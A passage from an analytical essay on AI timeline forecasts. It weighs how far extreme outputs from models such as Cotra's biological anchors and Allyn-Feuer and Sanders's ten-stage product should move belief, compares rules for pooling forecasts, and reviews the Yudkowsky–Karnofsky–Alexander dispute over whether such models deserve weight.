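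The original model's time-horizon method gave late dates little probability, and Lifland's 80% range ended in 2039. Even if the first doubling of the time horizon took 4.5 months, each later doubling took 10% longer than the one before, and a superhuman coder needed a horizon of 1,200 years, AI would get there in about 30 years, or 2055. Lifland's preferred method gave at least a 10% chance of a date after 2050, but the late end of the forecast changed greatly between revisions. After his update of May 2025, that method gave a 10% chance that the superhuman coder would come after 2095. By December, the new model gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would come after 2062, which was 33 years earlier, although the median had moved slightly later.

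The authors warn against using the model this way. They suggest that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's data began in 2019, so in 2025 that rule supported extrapolating to about 2031, and they say they "wouldn't dream" of confidently extending the trend for 30 years. Their simulations run into the 2050s and beyond, but the authors expect the model to become less reliable the further ahead it projects.

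The original forecast also assumed that there would be no major war, pandemic or deliberate slowdown. These assumptions may matter little over two years, but over 75 years they leave out much of what could prevent transformative AI. For transformative AI, automated coding would also have to lead to AI that can do most other work, and Lifland gave only a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years. Someone who wants a probability for 2100 has to estimate all of this separately.

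## How far a result near zero or near one should move belief

Two of the six models gave results that leave almost no doubt. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%, and Roodman's equation gives a chance of about 10⁻⁶⁹ that the world economy never explodes. A reader who adopts either number as her own belief assumes that the model behind it contains no serious mistake.

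### The chance that the calculation is wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), which came out of a debate about whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth, gives the example of a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument may be wrong, so its figure is the probability of catastrophe *if the argument is sound*. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it isn't, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe in that case. Together these add one in a million to the overall probability, which is then about a thousand times the report's figure and comes almost entirely from the possibility of a mistake.

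The same reasoning works for any model:

P = s·m + (1 − s)·f

Here m is the model's output. The soundness, s, is the probability that the model's structure is right enough for someone to use its output as it stands. The fallback probability, f, is the one she would assign if she learned that the model was unsound.

Suppose a reader gives a model a soundness of 60% and has a fallback probability of 50%. If the model returns 0.4%, her overall probability is 0.6 × 0.004 + 0.4 × 0.5, or about 20%. If it returns 99%, her overall probability is about 79%. No output could take her below 20% or above 80%. To end at 1% after an output of 0.4%, she would need to give the model a soundness of (0.5 − 0.01)/(0.5 − 0.004), or about 98.8%.

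The next table shows the overall probability for other values. A fallback of 27% is roughly the probability that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives to AGI by 2043.

| Soundness | Output 0.4%, fallback 50% | Output 0.4%, fallback 27% | Output 99%, fallback 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | 19% | 65% |
| 60% | 20% | 11% | 79% |
| 90% | 5% | 3% | 94% |
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 98.5% |

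Updating four of the ten stages in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's model to fit the evidence of 2026 raised the product of all ten from 0.4% to 4.9%. For a reader who is 60% confident that multiplying these stages is a sound way to forecast, and who would put the probability at 27% if it isn't, the update raises the overall probability only from 11% to 14%. If she instead kept the original product but became 90% confident in the method, her probability would fall from 11% to 3%. Her confidence in the method therefore matters more to her estimate than whether the product is 0.4% or 5%.

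Ord and colleagues say that their correction is usually tiny in absolute terms and worth making only when the stakes are very high. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire, for example, is too small to be worth correcting for. For transformative AI, the correction can be tens of percentage points, because few people who stopped trusting a model would then put the probability as low as one in a thousand.

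For results as extreme as Roodman's, the exact figure hardly matters. Someone who was 99.9% sure that his model was sound, and who would put the probability of an explosion at 50% if it wasn't, should still see a 1 in 2,000 chance of no explosion. That chance would be practically the same if the model had returned 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁶⁹. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, gave a similarly extreme figure, a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (Alexander 2010) distinguishes the confidence an argument yields from the lower confidence a person should have after allowing for flaws in the argument.

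If a model returns 0.4%, doubt about the model raises the overall probability, because nearly any fallback estimate is higher. Ord and colleagues note that doubt lowers the overall probability when the output is near one. For a middling output, such as Davidson's 20% by 2100, doubt can move the probability either way, depending on the fallback.

Their argument could itself be mistaken. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that she should take model outputs at face value. Averaging the model's 0.4% with 20% gives her about 10%, which is still about 25 times the model's output.

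### What to fall back on

It is tempting to use whatever one believed before reading about the model as the fallback probability. That can be wrong, because finding out that a model is unsound may itself be informative. Suppose the reader's earlier belief was 50%, and she expected that a model of this kind, if sound, would return about 60% on average. Her earlier belief then has to satisfy

50% = 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × f

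which makes f 35%. Part of her earlier confidence came from expecting a sound model to support it, and that part disappears if the model is unsound.

How a reader should revise her belief also depends on how the model is likely to fail. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's product of probabilities is badly wrong, the likeliest reasons are that errors at different stages are related or that some stage is unnecessary. Either would make the product too low, so a reader who learned that it was unsound might reasonably end up with a higher probability than she started with. If Cotra's model fails because computation turns out not to be the main obstacle, she should probably end up with a lower one, at least for early dates.

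Readers can also learn something from a model that is unsound as a whole. Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and a reader who hadn't considered this may expect more delays after learning it, even if she thinks multiplying ten probabilities is a mistake. The estimate she would use if the model is unsound should reflect everything she learned from the paper apart from its final number.

However, the fallback shouldn't already depend on the model being judged. Someone who formed her belief by reading Cotra's report can't use that belief as the fallback when judging it. The 27% in the table has the same weakness, since the Institute's experts may have read several of these models before answering.

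A fallback of 50% is not neutral either. If the startup founder in Karnofsky's example had a worthless spreadsheet, the right fallback would be the prior of one in a million. Transformative AI is much more plausible than that, but a reader whose fallback is 5% for 2043 ends at about 2% after an output of 0.4%, again assuming a 60% chance that the model is sound. She disagrees with the reader who ends at 20% only about what to believe without the model.

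### Estimating soundness

Ord and colleagues split soundness into three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model applies it adequately, and whether the calculations are correct. The probability that the whole argument is sound is then

P(theory) × P(model, given the theory) × P(calculations)

For a forecast like Cotra's, the theory is that enough training computation produces transformative AI, the model is her set of anchors and growth rates, and the calculation is the spreadsheet. A reader who gives these parts 80%, 80% and 95% chances of being correct gets a 61% chance that the whole argument is sound. To reach 98.8%, the reader would have to give each part about 99.6%.

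Theories, models and calculations have all failed in serious scientific work. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood nuclear physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was incomplete because nobody in his day knew that radioactive decay produces heat. As for calculations, a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found flaws in about 11% of the statistical results, and audits of spreadsheets in everyday use found errors in around 88%.

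Most such errors are harmless, so Ord and colleagues ask whether a theory or model is adequate for its purpose rather than whether it is correct. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's treatment of borderline running costs changes their result only from 0.4% to 0.6%, which is too small a difference to matter. The corrections to the AI Futures Project's first model nearly halved its probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and an error that large makes a model's output unusable.

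Retractions provide a lower limit on how often papers contain serious flaws. One statistical study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Judging by that rate alone, more than 99% of papers could be sound, but journals retract papers only for flaws that are both serious and noticed, and noticing a flaw can take years. In 1999, physicists used a chain of about 30 steps to calculate the risk from a collider at Brookhaven. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a gap in the safety argument. People can only observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it looked.

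How such models have done on quantities we can already check is a better guide to whether AI forecasts are sound. Cotra, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, and the AI Futures Project all missed badly on at least one of these quantities. A reader can replace a wrong input and keep the rest of a model, so these errors don't show that the models' structures are wrong. But the errors were in the parts that were easiest to research. It is hard to see how anyone could be 98.8% sure of the parts that nobody can check yet, such as how much computation a transformative system needs.

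A second model that reaches the same result in a different way can make the case for that result sounder. The safety case for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments, all of which would have to fail for there to be any danger. The first is that black holes should evaporate at once. If they don't, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have left dangerous ones trapped in the Earth, which has survived. If both claims are wrong, the survival of dense stars shows that any black hole would grow too slowly to matter.

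Suppose two AI models each have a soundness of 60% and return the same low probability for the same event. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. But several of the best-known models assume that computation is what limits AI. Suppose that assumption has a 75% chance of being adequate, and each model has an 80% chance of being sound if it is. Each model still has a soundness of 60%, but the chance that both are unsound is now 28%. However many models of this kind people build, the chance that all of them are unsound never falls below 25%.

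### Treating the output as evidence

The soundness formula assumes that a sound model's output is the right thing to believe. A reader can do without that assumption by treating the output as an instrument reading. She asks how often she would see such a reading if transformative AI were coming this century, and how often if it weren't. By Bayes' rule,

odds afterwards = odds before × P(output, if it comes) / P(output, if it doesn't)

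Suppose a model would return a probability of 95% or more in 90% of the worlds where transformative AI arrives this century, and in 60% of the worlds where it doesn't. Such a result is 1.5 times as likely if transformative AI is coming, so a reader who started at even odds should move to 3 to 2, or 60%. She moves by only ten percentage points because the model would probably have returned 95% or more even if transformative AI weren't coming.

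The rule also limits how far any output can move her belief. The top of the fraction is at most one, so the ratio is at most one divided by the bottom. Suppose the model would return 95% or more in 60% of the worlds without transformative AI. The ratio is then at most 1.67, so if she starts at 50%, she can't go above 62.5%, even if the model would return such a result in every world with transformative AI. To go from 50% to 95%, she needs a ratio of 19, which requires that the model return such a high result in no more than about 5% of the worlds without transformative AI. If it would return that result in every world, the ratio is one and her belief should not change. So before giving weight to an extreme result, she should check whether the model could have returned anything else.

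Roodman's model is poor evidence about AI by this test. World output up to 2019 would look almost the same whether AI research gets stuck in 2030 or succeeds, so the equation would give near certainty either way. The AI Futures Project's original curve has a related fault. Because its doubling times shrank, its dates hardly depended on the starting horizon, so an early date was weak evidence that the measured horizon was already long.

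Cotra's model is more informative about early dates than about late ones. The inputs she considered defensible gave probabilities of transformative AI from 2% to 45% by 2036, so that result depends heavily on facts about computation. For 2100 they gave 60% to 90%. Her 80% estimate for this century should move beliefs less, because none of those inputs would have made transformative AI look unlikely.

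The ten-stage model can give results well above zero, since the same stages gave 41% for 2100. But cautious people who multiply many stages often get low probabilities for things that then happen, as Silver did with Trump's nomination. Suppose such a model would give less than 1% in 60% of the worlds where transformative AGI doesn't arrive by 2043, and in 30% of those where it does. After seeing a result below 1%, a reader who started with a 27% probability of arrival by 2043 should lower it to about 16%.

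These likelihoods are guesses. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, point out a similar difficulty with learning from other people's opinions. Bayes' rule requires probabilities for what the other person would conclude under each hypothesis, and the person learning may never have set any. Setting them for a model's results is no easier, since nobody has a sample of worlds in which to run the model. Someone could run it on invented data, or on past technologies as Davidson suggested, to see how often it returns an extreme result for something that never happened.

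Even with rough likelihoods, the evidence method is useful because it can show that a reader has set soundness too high. For an output of 95% and a fallback of 50%, a soundness of 60% gives an overall probability of 77%. The likelihoods of 90% and 60% gave an overall probability of only 60%, which matches a soundness of about 22%. A reader who holds both sets of numbers has to change something, because she can't believe both that the model would usually return 95% whatever was going to happen and that its output is probably right.

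She should also reconsider soundness after seeing the output. If a thermometer reads −40°C in July, most people conclude that it is broken. Suppose she gives a model a soundness of 60% beforehand and thinks that it has a 5% chance of returning less than 1% if it is sound, and a 20% chance if it isn't. When it returns 0.4%, the soundness should fall to

(0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 27%

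Her overall probability is then about 36% instead of 20%, if she keeps a fallback of 50%.

This is legitimate, but it would let people dismiss any result they dislike by saying that only a broken model could have produced it. The best protection is to set the probabilities before looking at the output, much as Kaufman decided in advance how likely revival had to be for him to sign up for cryonics. Readers who have already seen the output can ask how likely they would have thought the same model was to be sound if it had returned 60%.

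### Requirements and routes

How much an extreme probability should move belief also depends on whether it concerns something transformative AI requires or something that would produce it. Transformative AI can't be more likely than any condition it requires. A 5% chance of enough chips therefore caps the probability of transformative AI at 5%, but a 95% chance doesn't make transformative AI likely by itself, because other requirements could still fail.

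If a route to transformative AI would be enough by itself, a probability near one for that route should move belief more than a probability near zero. Suppose there is a 95% chance that someone builds cheap brain emulations, and that these would transform the world. Transformative AI is then at least 95% likely, counting emulations as AI. A 5% chance of brain emulation would put almost no limit on the total, since AI could arrive in some other way.

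The table classifies the six models by what their outputs measure.

| Model | What the output is a probability of | Relation to transformative AI | Which extreme result would matter more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Success at all ten stages | Requirements, on their definition | Low |
| AI Futures Project | Automated coding | Requirement, if AI must do nearly all work | Low |
| Cotra | Someone can afford to train a transformative model | Route, if computation is enough | High |
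| Epoch's Direct Approach | Someone can afford a model that writes like an expert | Route, if such a model is as able as the expert | High |
| Roodman | Output explodes | Implies AI only if nothing else could cause the explosion | High, given that link |
| Davidson | AGI, for someone who knows little about it | Neither | Neither |

The structure of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's model can therefore support the kind of extreme result they got. Lifland's estimate of 90% or more for automated coding by 2100 doesn't show that an AI able to do nearly all work will arrive. Such an AI could also write code, so his estimate only sets an upper limit on its probability. Cotra's conservative estimate of 2% by 2036 is also weak evidence against transformative AI by then, because the estimate covers only one way of building it.

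The cap in each row depends heavily on its "if", which may be false. Suppose a reader gives a 5% chance to making enough robots in time, but is only 90% sure that transformative AI needs robots. The cap is then 0.9 × 5% + 10%, or 14.5%. Ten of those 14.5 percentage points come from the possibility that robots aren't needed, just as most of the risk in a physicist's safety report comes from the chance of a mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI doesn't include robots, so this cap doesn't apply to it.

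Davidson's model fits neither description because its 20% is a prior. A reader should update it on the evidence she has seen instead of multiplying it by the probability that the model is sound.

### Combining several models

Pooling means combining several probabilities for the same event into one. The soundness formula is a simple example, because it takes a weighted average of the model output and the fallback. With more than one model, several rules are possible, and they can give very different answers. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each rule is correct. The table shows what some of these rules give for probabilities of 30% and 80%.

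| Rule | When it is correct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | Exactly one source applies, and each is equally likely to be the one | 55% |
| Average the log odds | Both sources report the same evidence, among other cases | 57% |
| Multiply the odds | The sources have independent evidence and both started from 50% | 63% |
| Take the larger | Two routes to the event, and the likelier one works whenever the other does | 80% |
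| Chance that at least one works | Two independent routes to the event | 86% |

Averaging log odds (the logarithms of the odds) is the same as multiplying the odds together and taking a root, so people also call this rule the geometric mean of the odds, or logarithmic pooling.

In its review of forecasts, Epoch AI asked eight of its staff how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. It scaled each person's answers to add up to one, then averaged them across the staff to get each model's weight. The insights-based model in its table starts with a guess at what share of the discoveries needed for AI have already been made, then assumes that new ones arrive at a steady rate.

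| Model | By 2050 | By 2100 | Average weight | Lowest and highest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 47% | 78% | 50% | 14% to 83% |
| Davidson's estimate | 11% | 20% | 28% | 8% to 50% |
| Jumps in economic growth | 8% | 21% | 16% | 4% to 29% |
| Insights-based model | 8% | 15% | 3% | 0% to 15% |
| Brain emulation | 25% | 88% | 3% | 0% to 7% |

The printed weighted average for 2100 is 54%, but the entries in the table average to about 51%, because Epoch AI fitted a smooth curve to each model's dates and averaged the curves. This three-point difference hardly matters when the weights are so uncertain. The average is about 33% with the weights of the staff member who trusted Cotra's model least, and about 69% with the weights of the one who trusted it most.

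For 2100, averaging the probabilities in this table gives 51%, and so does averaging their log odds. For 2050, the first method gives 29% and the second 24%. The results are close because no entry is near zero or one. Epoch AI warns that its own totals, by contrast, depend on the pooling rule even more than on the weights.

Averaging probabilities and averaging log odds can give very different results when one model's estimate is extreme. Suppose one model has a fifth of the weight and returns one in a million, while all the others return 50%. Averaging the probabilities gives 40%. Averaging the log odds gives about 6%, because a 50% estimate has log odds of zero, so the pooled odds are one in a million raised to the power of one-fifth, or about 1 to 16. If the extreme model returned one in a billion, averaging the probabilities would still give 40%, but averaging the log odds would give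 1.6%.

The main argument for averaging probabilities is that it follows from the laws of probability if exactly one of the models is right. Epoch AI gives this as its reason for averaging. The total probability is then the sum of each model's output multiplied by the chance that its assumptions hold.

But the argument assumes the models are competing estimates of the same probability, and these five are not quite that, because one group could train a transformative model and another could emulate a brain. If Cotra's 78% and the emulation model's 88% are both right for their own routes, and either route is enough, the probability of transformative AI by 2100 is at least 88%, and 97% if the routes are independent. Averaging the two figures gives 83%, which is below the 88% minimum.

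Weights that add up to one also assign no probability to every model being wrong. Reserving a fifth of the weight for that possibility would change the 51% to 45% if the probability used in that case were 20%, and to 57% if it were 80%.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives another reason to prefer the plain average. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. By symmetry, each event should get a third, and averaging the probabilities gives that. Averaging the log odds gives each event about 32.5%, so the three add up to only about 97%. The same can happen when pooling the probabilities that transformative AI will arrive by 2043, between 2043 and 2100, or later or never. A commenter replied that one can rescale the results to add up to 100%, but the pooled probability of an event then depends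 on which other events the experts were asked about.

The post also objects that log odds have no upper or lower limit, so one unreliable source can shift their average by any amount. This is a serious problem for models like Roodman's. If a model with a fifth of the weight returned a 10⁻⁶⁹ chance of no explosion, and all the others returned 50%, the pooled chance of no explosion would be about one in 60 trillion. Giving a model only a fifth of the weight should not leave anyone that sure of its conclusion.

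The best argument for averaging log odds is that a very low probability can reflect real knowledge. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts the weight that the rule gives to such probabilities as an advantage. If nine people say that a lottery ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning and a tenth person says one in ten, the average of their probabilities is about one in 100, which would make the ticket well worth buying. Averaging the log odds gives roughly one in 20 million.

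Averaging log odds also fits well with learning from evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that if two people update on their own evidence and then pool their probabilities for every detailed outcome this way, they get the same result as if they had pooled first and then updated on all the evidence. But Pettigrew and Weisberg add that someone who knows all those probabilities can usually work out the other person's evidence, and might as well update on it directly. When two people share only their opinions about an underlying chance, averaging log odds understates what they know together. If one has seen 70 heads in 100 tosses of a coin and the other has seen 30 heads in another 100, they end up as though they had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses instead of 100 in 200.

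Averaging log odds also has a good record. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) reports that it does very well on real forecasts, and adds that the choice of averaging method should depend on the context and on how the forecasts are scored. Averaging log odds is a natural choice when the score heavily penalizes giving a tiny probability to something that then happens. However, the evidence comes mostly from people forecasting events that resolved within a few years, and nobody has a comparable record for models of the next century.

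How far an extreme result should move belief depends mostly on where the number comes from. People who have seen more evidence usually give more extreme answers, which is why averaging log odds tends to work on their forecasts. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who had each followed the same unfolding event up to a different point, and found that averaging log odds did better in that setting. But Roodman and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not get extreme results by seeing far more evidence than other modellers. Roodman's 10⁻⁶⁹ comes from an equation that allows only explosion or collapse, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders got 0.4% by multiplying ten moderate numbers.

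Epoch AI averaged the probabilities from models, but averaged the log odds from surveys and personal forecasts because it saw those as closer to final beliefs. The surveys and personal forecasts together gave an 88% probability of transformative AI by 2100. For the models in this dispute, averaging probabilities is the safer rule, as long as the reader allows for the possibility that all of them are wrong and doesn't treat models of different routes to transformative AI as competing estimates. Multiplying the odds would be a mistake, because it would turn two results of 80% into 94% by assuming that both models started from 50% and had independent evidence, when both may have extrapolated the same trend in computation.

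## The dispute over whether such models deserve weight

The Epoch AI staff member who trusted Cotra's model least still gave it 14% of the weight, but Yudkowsky would give it none. He explained why in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue in which he argues with Moravec, Open Philanthropy, and a character called Humbali who keeps urging him to be humbler. Karnofsky defended Cotra's report, Alexander has reviewed it twice, and people were still arguing about it in 2026.

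### The case for giving them no weight

Yudkowsky thinks the date of AGI depends on how much computation people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computation AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Anyone can graph the growth of computation, but knowledge is hard to measure, and almost nobody has any idea how much computation AGI would take at a given level of it. He thinks this last unknown alone is enough to ruin the forecast.

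He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Suppose the law is exactly true, the smartest people have an IQ of 190, and somebody estimates that destroying the world currently takes 200. Then someone will be able to do it in 15 years. The arithmetic is right, but the 200 is made up, so the result is meaningless. Estimating the threshold in five different ways, with a wide range around each estimate, would only add more made-up numbers.

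In Cotra's model, the training requirement corresponds to the 200. Yudkowsky points out that a human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive in the year engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. That comparison looks silly because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we don't know the details. Moravec's 1988 forecast had the same problem. By 2010, supercomputers were as fast as he had predicted, but nobody knew how to turn one into a mind.

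Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, which Yudkowsky takes to imply a gain of about 50 times between 2006 and 2021. If so, a programmer using the methods of 2006 should have been able to match anything AI did in 2021 by using 50 times as much computation. He finds this absurd, because the older methods mostly couldn't use that much computation. In 2007 the winners of a Netflix contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 separate models, since there was no standard way to get better results by training one much larger model.

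This is his best argument. A halving time measures how fast people reduce the resources needed for something they already know how to do, so it is a poor guide to when they will first be able to do something new.

Yudkowsky also objects to the length and caution of Cotra's report. She calculated the requirement in several ways and listed many reasons why she might be wrong. He thinks this makes readers trust the result more, when she should have discarded the estimate because of so much doubt. He would rather forecasters admitted that they don't know and planned on getting no more than two years' warning.

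But he also says that Cotra's dates are too late, which is odd if her method is uninformative. Open Philanthropy's character raises this objection in the dialogue, and he concedes that it is partly fair. He replies that the two claims are separate, because he has his own reasons for expecting AGI sooner. He also offers one argument for people who insist on using biology. As researchers learn more, the computation they need should move away from the amount evolution used and towards the amount one brain uses, so an estimate based on today's methods will probably be too high. He doesn't put much faith in this argument, and anyone who does has already given the biological figures some weight.

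### Karnofsky's bounds

Karnofsky accepts many of these criticisms. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he says that people almost certainly won't build transformative AI in the brute-force way Cotra modelled, and that her model ignores factors almost certain to matter. He uses her model only to work out which probabilities a person could reasonably defend, whereas a climate model's output is a best guess because the model tries to include every major influence on temperature.

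His argument about 2100 goes as follows:

1. By then, according to Cotra's projections, a project could afford as much computation as all the animals in history have performed. That should be enough for nearly any method.
2. Researchers would also have had 80 years to solve the other problems, which is longer than programmable computers have existed.
3. He would therefore be "significantly surprised" if nobody had developed transformative AI.
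4. He turns this surprise into a probability, lowers it somewhat because such a large claim carries a burden of proof, and arrives at about two in three.

He doesn't say how much he lowered the figure for 2100, but he does for 2060. Being "mildly surprised" would normally mean a probability of 60% to 65%, which he lowered to 50%, dividing the odds by 1.5 to 1.9. If he applied the same discount to 2100, he must have started from 75% to 79%, almost exactly what Cotra's model gave.

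| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Lowest he finds defensible | Highest he finds defensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% | 90% |

He also answers the comparison with 20 watts in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He says he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if it had gained insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses, and if it were only now approaching the power of a human brain. He thinks computation fits this pattern. That is a good reply to the charge that the biological figures have no connection with AI. It is stronger now that several more years of extra computation have brought better systems, but it still doesn't show how much computation is enough.

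### Do the bounds follow?

Cotra's model gives about an 80% chance that someone can afford the necessary computation by 2100. Suppose a reader accepts this but thinks there is only a 40% chance that everything else needed will be in place by then, including training data, physical experiments, regulation and peace. Leaving aside cheaper routes to transformative AI, her probability is 32%, just below the lowest figure Karnofsky can sympathise with. Her 40% may be too low, but it isn't absurd. The lower bound therefore depends mainly on his judgement that 80 years is long enough to solve the other problems, a question Cotra's model does not address.

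The 90% limit has even less to do with computation. Karnofsky chose it because forecasting so far ahead is hard, which was a sensible reason for caution in 2021. Someone who has since watched AI take over much of the work of AI research has evidence he lacked, and could reasonably assign a higher probability.

Yudkowsky's main objection to the bounds is that a method's cost limits the date of transformative AI only if the method works. He suspected that a network like GPT-3, enlarged to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something fairly similar would probably work, given decades to refine it. AI systems have since gone well beyond GPT-4, which favours Karnofsky's view. But developers also added much more reinforcement learning and let systems reason at length before answering, so this progress isn't a clean test of Yudkowsky's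 guess about enlarging the network.

Karnofsky's range for 2036 has fared worst. The 10% minimum still looks sensible, since even the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives AGI about a 20% chance by 2039, but the 50% maximum now looks too low. Karnofsky argued that every case he had heard for such an early date needed several uncertain things to go right. He also thought that if training required long-horizon tasks, nobody could afford enough computation by then. His maximum was close to the 45% that Cotra got from her most aggressive inputs. But if effective compute grows as fast as it has since 2020, her own weights give about 70%. Metaculus forecasters give AGI a 50% chance by 2033, although AGI as defined there is an easier target than an industrial revolution.

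If correcting a growth rate can raise the model's probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 18% to 70%, then an estimate above 50% was always defensible. None of this shows that transformative AI will arrive by then. Karnofsky's approach works better for 2100, because Cotra's result for that year depends much less on growth rates.

### Alexander's case for small updates

Alexander takes a position between the two in his February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten. He argues that the structure of Cotra's model held up because AI improved fairly smoothly and mainly through developers' use of more effective compute. He attributes most of the error in her date to one input, the speed of algorithmic progress. He recommends using such models for small updates, which can turn near-total uncertainty into partial uncertainty.

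He also warns against what he calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, the belief that if a forecast may be wrong, everything will probably stay normal. A reader who discards Cotra's model still needs some view about 2050, and the view that AI will change very little by then is also a forecast that needs reasons. The model's main error was to predict slower progress than has occurred.

Yudkowsky makes a similar point against Humbali, who thinks that anyone unsure of an early forecast should move towards Cotra's later and wider one. Suppose someone, out of humility, spreads her probability so widely that her median date for AGI is 50,000 years away. She is then roughly 99% sure that nobody will build AGI in the next thousand years. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't favour later dates. Karnofsky largely agrees. He says Cotra's report is mainly for people who assume transformative AI is far off,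 and that it gives people who expect AI soon on other grounds no reason to change their minds.

Alexander is right about the fallacy, but he makes too much of the claim that the model's structure held up. His evidence is about how fast computation and AI performance grew. Nobody has built transformative AI, so nobody knows whether the amount of computation it needs is near Cotra's anchors. Alexander also notes that a corrected version of the model gives 2030, which matches the current mood among forecasters. That agreement is weak support when many of them are extrapolating the same trends.

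The structure is also hard to falsify, because effective compute treats every improvement in method as extra computation. Once an improvement has happened, a modeller can nearly always express it that way. Yudkowsky predicted in 2021 that someone would eventually choose a trend in hindsight and claim that everything had followed it.

In reply to Alexander's review, a critic on the forum LessWrong pointed to systems that reason at length before they answer. The recent speed-up owes a lot to these systems, and the critic thinks they are just the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander had considered them and decided the change was too small to count as a new paradigm. One commenter agreed with Alexander, arguing that such reasoning soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace growth in training for long. Both sides can claim to have been right because nobody had said beforehand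 how large a change would count.

### What averaging can't repair

The LessWrong critic mainly objects to combining rough guesses. Physicists often estimate something by multiplying several quantities that they know only roughly. If five quantities are each typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of about five. But this works only if the person knows each quantity to within a factor of two or so, because an error of a factor of a billion in one of them would make the answer wrong by about as much.

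Averaging several estimates has the same weakness. If one team estimates the benefits of malaria nets from a trial and another from population statistics, the average will often be better than either estimate, because both teams are measuring the same thing and make different mistakes. But if ten laboratories measured how much power a brain uses, their average would be very close to the true figure and still wouldn't help us predict when AGI will arrive. Likewise, if Yudkowsky is right that the biological figures are irrelevant, averaging six of them doesn't improve the forecast.

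The critic goes further and argues that the evolution anchor, which mostly counts computation by nematodes, should make readers distrust the others. The critic compares the model to an economist who predicts growth of 2.5%, but gives a 10% chance to the Second Coming and another 10% to the arrival of aliens with advanced technology. Even if the two cancelled out in the average, a prime minister would have reason to distrust the economist. The critic admits that this comparison is exaggerated, and it is also unfair to Cotra. She used evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to find intelligence by blind search, which is a reasonable question if nobody finds a better method.

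The general point about averaging still holds, and it applies to Alexander's defence. He notes that removing the extreme anchors barely changes the result, but this shows only that the result depends on the middle anchors, which someone still has to justify.

### Did the answer come first?

A more serious charge is that modellers adjust their inputs until the answer looks respectable. The writer Charles Platt once joked that AI forecasts always put strong AI 30 years away, and Cotra's 2020 report had a median of 2050, exactly 30 years later. Yudkowsky suggested in 2021 that adjustable inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, had let her reach that figure. He returned to the subject in December 2025, in a LessWrong thread about whether long timelines had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding.

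A commenter on Alexander's 2026 review made the charge more carefully, suggesting that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, social pressure might have led her to change other inputs to keep a reasonable-sounding date. This would be ordinary motivated reasoning rather than deceit. As evidence, the commenter noted that Cotra's 2022 revision moved in the same direction as the views of people around her, and that she attributed it more to thinking and conversation than to events.

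This can happen without anyone manipulating a spreadsheet. Another commenter argued that an organisation can give the job to someone who will sincerely reach a conclusion that doesn't shock it. Readers create pressure too. One admirer of Cotra's report said he would have discounted it if she had been right about algorithms.

Platt's joke is weak evidence, however. Karnofsky's median was 40 years away, and he knew people who had used Cotra's analysis to reach medians of 15 years or less. A commenter on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* fitted a line to past AI forecasts, which predicted that a report like Cotra's would put AI more than 30 years away. When the commenter excluded forecasts of dates beyond 2100, the median gap between forecast and predicted arrival was 25 years. Forecasters do often put AI a few decades away, but the gap isn't consistently close to 30 years.

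Alexander looked into the charge and came to believe it less. He said that Cotra had little freedom to choose a different figure because she had only one study of algorithmic progress to work from. This is only partly convincing. The study found that the computation needed had halved every 16 months, and Cotra also cited a summary of older work that gave 13 to 36 months. She chose two to three years. Using 16 months without adjustment would have closed the gap between GPT-3 and the middle of her anchors in about 2043 instead of 2050. This input could therefore have moved her date by about seven years, but not by the 20 needed to reach 2030. The commenter replied that her 2022 revision listed about five other changes that shortened her timeline.

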